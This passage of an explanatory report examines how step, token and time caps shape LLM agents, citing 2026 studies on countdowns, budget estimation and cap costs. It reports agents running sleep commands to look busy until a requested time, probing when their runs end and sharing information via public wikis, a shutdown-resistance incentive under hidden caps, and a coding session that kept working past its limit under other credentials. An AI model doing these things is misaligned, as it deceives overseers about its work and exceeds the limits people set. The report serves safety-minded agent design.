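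*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) incidentally tested a hidden cap on language models. Its games always lasted 15 rounds, and the prompts gave the current round but not the total. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. This doesn't measure how much hiding the total helped, because the players could also exchange messages and no comparison group was told the total. Pal and colleagues made that comparison and found that hiding the end changed the behaviour of only one model in five. Among people, *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (Normann and Wallace, 2004) found no significant difference in cooperation rates between known, unknown and random ends. Hiding the end therefore helps most with models such as Gemini 3 Pro, which cooperate until they know that nobody can retaliate.

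A random end also prevents a last-minute gamble, because the expected time left doesn't fall. The average length still matters. An assistant with a budget of 10 stays cautious if it always expects another 1,000 steps, but if it always expects only ten more, it has an incentive to give the extreme answer throughout.

The drawback is that the agent can't prepare for the end, as with Holtman's design, which leaves the cap out of the agent's model. The coding agent that earned points for waiting knew the cap, so it submitted its patch on the last step. If the cap is hidden and the agent expects only random power cuts, it never submits the patch.

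Hiding which round is the last can also keep an agent's incentive to resist shutdown from fading, as a moving horizon does. An agent that always expects the same number of further steps has as much reason to resist just before the hidden cap as at the start. If the agent is unsure of the stopping rate, the incentive may even grow.

In a chain of runs, an agent may also discover a hidden cap, because the notes that one run leaves for the next can reveal where earlier runs stopped. Designers would have to vary the cap or keep that information out of the notes.

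Designers may be able to avoid some of these losses by ending an agent's dealings with others before its run ends. They could close the exchange at a random, undisclosed step, then give the agent a known number of steps alone to submit or save its work. The other agents would never know which exchange was the last, and the agent would still have time to finish. An agent with a small budget could still gamble in those final steps, so designers would also have to make it bear the full loss or restrict what it can do then.

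## Language-model agents working under step, token and time limits

An agent can plan for a known end only if it can tell how close the end is. A language model can count steps fairly easily because each one appears in its history. Tokens and minutes are harder to track because the model has no internal clock. The agent also has to judge how much work remains. Experiments from 2026 suggest that current models are often bad at judging both how close the end is and how much work remains, with large differences between models.

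### Showing the time left

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer. One agent played the hiring manager and the other the candidate, and they had four, five or six minutes to agree on salary, holidays and other terms. Each message used up time at the speed of human speech, 150 words per minute. Some pairs learned the limit only at the start, while others also saw the remaining seconds at every turn.

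When both agents were GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model then used in ChatGPT, 4% of pairs reached a deal without the countdown and 32% with it. The offers were about equally good in both cases, but agents with the countdown accepted them more often.

With a limit of five messages instead of a number of minutes, 99% of pairs made a deal, so the model was able to negotiate. The timed negotiations without a countdown averaged almost seven messages, so there was usually room for a deal. The comparison isn't exact, because under a message limit the agents don't have to consider how much time a longer message takes.

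Agents don't always need to know exactly how much time is left. Reminding them at every turn to act with urgency, without giving a figure, produced even more deals than the countdown. In a later round of tests, Sehgal and colleagues told some agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time before each move. The shares of negotiations that ended in a deal were as follows:

| Model | Told the limit once | Told to track the time | Shown the time left |
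|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

The countdown didn't help every model. Qwen3-8B with reasoning off made deals about 31% of the time, with or without the countdown. When reasoning was on, it reasoned for so long before each message that it almost never made a deal.

An agent that knows its time limit but has no clock may behave much as if it didn't know when the episode would end. Designers who want an agent to prepare for the limit should therefore show it the time left and test whether it responds.

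### Judging what a task still needs

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell, partway through a task, how many more resources they will use and whether they can still finish. They first recorded each agent doing the task, then showed the same model the record up to each turn and asked it either to give a range for the remaining resource use or to declare the task impossible. Because they asked afterwards, the measurements did not include the resources used to make the estimates.

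The tests covered five models and four kinds of task: box-pushing puzzles, questions that require searching, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. Each puzzle was limited to 2,500 tokens, for example, and each repair to 160 turns.

In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of their budget. Their predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. For every combination of model and task, they underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them.

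Being good at a task didn't guarantee good estimates of its remaining cost. Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most search questions correctly (75.8%), but its estimated ranges contained the true remaining cost only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The late warnings still have some use. Ending a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. For example, if 100 runs cost \$1 each and 40 fail, a rule that halves the cost of the failed runs saves \$20. If it also loses three successes, it is worthwhile only if each success is worth less than about \$7.

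Training can improve the warnings. Fine-tuning on examples raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at judging whether it could finish a puzzle from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training with reinforcement learning, only 47% of its estimated ranges for resource use contained the true figure. When Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone, the model either declared every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format. An agent that could end its own runs might likewise learn to give up on every task, so designers who reward it for recognising hopeless tasks have to check for this.

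### Working for a requested time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested whether agents can control how long they work. They added an instruction to 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, telling the agent to work for a full period of between about a minute and 60 hours. Each agent did each task three times, with the requested time typically quadrupling from one run to the next. The requested time was not enforced, but a hidden cutoff at twice the longest request for the task ended the few runs that reached it.

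| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. It followed requests much more closely on open-ended work, where there was always something left to improve. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable and Astra in each other's software on a subset of the tasks, most of the gap between the two remained, so it comes mainly from the models.

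An agent that stops on time has not necessarily worked until then. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose records could be classified, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work. The longest requested time for a task was usually 16 times the shortest, but it raised the score on only about a quarter of tasks.

When no time was requested, the agents also forecast their run times poorly. All three gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median runs took 13 minutes (Fable), 10 (Astra) and 6 (Sol). Lin and colleagues found the opposite error, though they tested other models and mostly measured tokens or turns. Either error is a reason not to let an agent set its own cap, because a forecast that is too high makes the cap loose and one that is too low cuts off useful work.

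Agents get much of their information about elapsed time from clues such as timestamps in their records. When these clues were removed, the typical error in Sol's estimates of how long a finished run had taken rose from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.4.

An agent can also try to find out when its run will end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents, believed to come from internal OpenAI runs, that used an external "heartbeat" to probe when their runs would end and shared information through public wikis. Designers therefore can't assume that a hidden cap will stay hidden.

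### Teaching an agent to pace itself

Training an agent under a token cap doesn't necessarily teach it to work within a smaller budget. *Engagement Process* (2026) compares versions of Qwen3-8B trained on maths problems. One version had a cap of 8,000 tokens and got a reward for any correct answer. Another got the reward only for correct answers that stayed within a requested budget of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

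In tests, both versions were asked to use at most 1,000 tokens, though the actual cap was much higher. The version trained without the budget in its reward answered 79% of problems correctly, but only 28% correctly within the budget. The version trained with the budget in its reward answered 73% correctly within the budget. It learned about the limit from how the designers scored overruns.

Agents can also be trained with information about their remaining budget. In *Timely Machine* (2026), an ordinary Qwen3-8B failed to adapt when its time budget fell by a quarter, while a model trained to check the remaining time with a tool finished more tasks on time. Under one prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent sees after each step how many tokens it has left and how many it just used. Before the next step, it must state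 how many it will use and keep to that number.

### What a step cap costs

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding*, built an agent that answers questions about long videos by calling tools, such as one that transcribes speech. With some models, poor planning led to a loop of nearly identical tool calls that ended without an answer. They therefore capped each run at 125 steps, or about 42 tool calls. Starting at 65% of the budget, the software warns the model to stop rechecking and commit to an answer. When too few steps remain for another call, it disables the tools and makes the model answer from the evidence it has.

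They tried four caps on 217 questions that had made a different model fail to answer.

| Cap | Correct answers | Average tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| 75 steps | 41.9% | 37,500 |
| 100 steps | 42.9% | 37,800 |
| 125 steps | 43.8% | 42,000 |
| 150 steps | 42.9% | 44,700 |

Every run ended with an answer. Accuracy peaked at a cap of 125 steps, but with only two more correct answers than at 100 or 150, which could easily be chance. Raising the cap from 100 to 125 steps increased token use by 11%, so the lower cap looks at least as good on these questions.

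Without the warnings, 32 of the 217 runs gave no answer, and accuracy at the 125-step cap fell to 35.0%. The forced answer evidently didn't guarantee a result in this test, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the warnings and the forced answer each contribute.

The scoring also favours forcing an answer, because a missing answer is marked wrong and a guess might be right. With five options per question, as in one of the benchmarks, random guesses would get about six of the 32 right. Forcing answers gained 19 correct ones, so the agent was probably using evidence it had already found. In ordinary use, though, a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. The software could label forced answers so that users know the agent ran out of steps.

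The right cap also depends on the model. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 600 workplace tasks in which other agents give them false or outdated information, such as a report that a failed software release is healthy. The usual cap was 20 steps, and every task had a known solution of at most 18 steps. Claude Opus 5 hit the cap in 0.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash hit it in 89.2%. Lai and colleagues then raised the cap for several models.

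| Model | Stopped by the 20-step cap | Passed with 20 steps | Passed with 30 steps | Passed with 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5% | 25.2% | 25.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 40.7% | 20.3% | 26.0% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66.8% | 12.8% | 19.0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.2% | 3.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% |

When the cap rose from 20 to 40 steps, Gemini 3.8 Flash went from well behind Gemini 3.7 Flash to slightly ahead. The lead at 40 steps could be chance, but Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 30.7% with 60 steps, when it rarely hit the cap. It investigates for longer before acting, so the 20-step cap cut off a lot of useful work. Gemini 3.5 Flash often repeated itself, and the 40-step cap still stopped it in 44% of tasks. Trying a higher cap can help distinguish useful work cut short from repetition, which can't be done from the share of runs that hit a cap alone.

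Designers can calculate the cost of each extra success gained by raising the step cap. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the reported costs imply that raising the cap from 20 steps to 40 solved 98 more tasks at about \$2.80 each, and raising it from 40 to 60 solved nine more at about \$8 each. A designer who wants shorter runs for safety can use the same figures to see how many solved tasks a lower cap would lose.

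More reasoning did not always improve results under a step cap. With a 20-step cap, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 13.5% of tasks at low reasoning effort and 3.0% at high effort. At low effort, it hit the cap in 38.7% of tasks.

### Scoring work that the cap cut off

Each task in Lai and colleagues' benchmark has several checks, and a run that hits the cap fails those it hasn't reached. Gemini 3.5 Flash didn't reach 57% of the checks that required a language model's judgement. It passed 46% of the ones it reached, but only 20% of all of them. If scores counted only the checks each model reached, Gemini 3.7 Flash would rise from ninth to third on this part of the benchmark.

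The total score is the relevant one for a user who needs the whole task done. The score on the work reached is more useful for deciding whether to raise the cap, although it can overstate a model's ability if the early checks are easier. In shortest-path terms, the designers' choice of score sets the penalty for a forced end, and it can change which agent looks best.

An agent that chooses to end its run can also leave work unfinished. GPT-6 Astra had a 40-step cap and hit it in only 1% of tasks, but it often stopped without releasing a lock on a shared resource or handing the task to another agent. Both Astra and Claude Opus 5 failed more than 58% of such closing actions. A hard cap would leave the same locks in place, so software outside the agent has to release them when the run ends.

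### A limit that covered only the session

In an August 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user reported that a coding session reached its usage limit, then wrote and started programs that continued the work and spent money under other credentials. This is one user's report, but it illustrates why a limit has to cover everything a run starts, including processes that use a different account.
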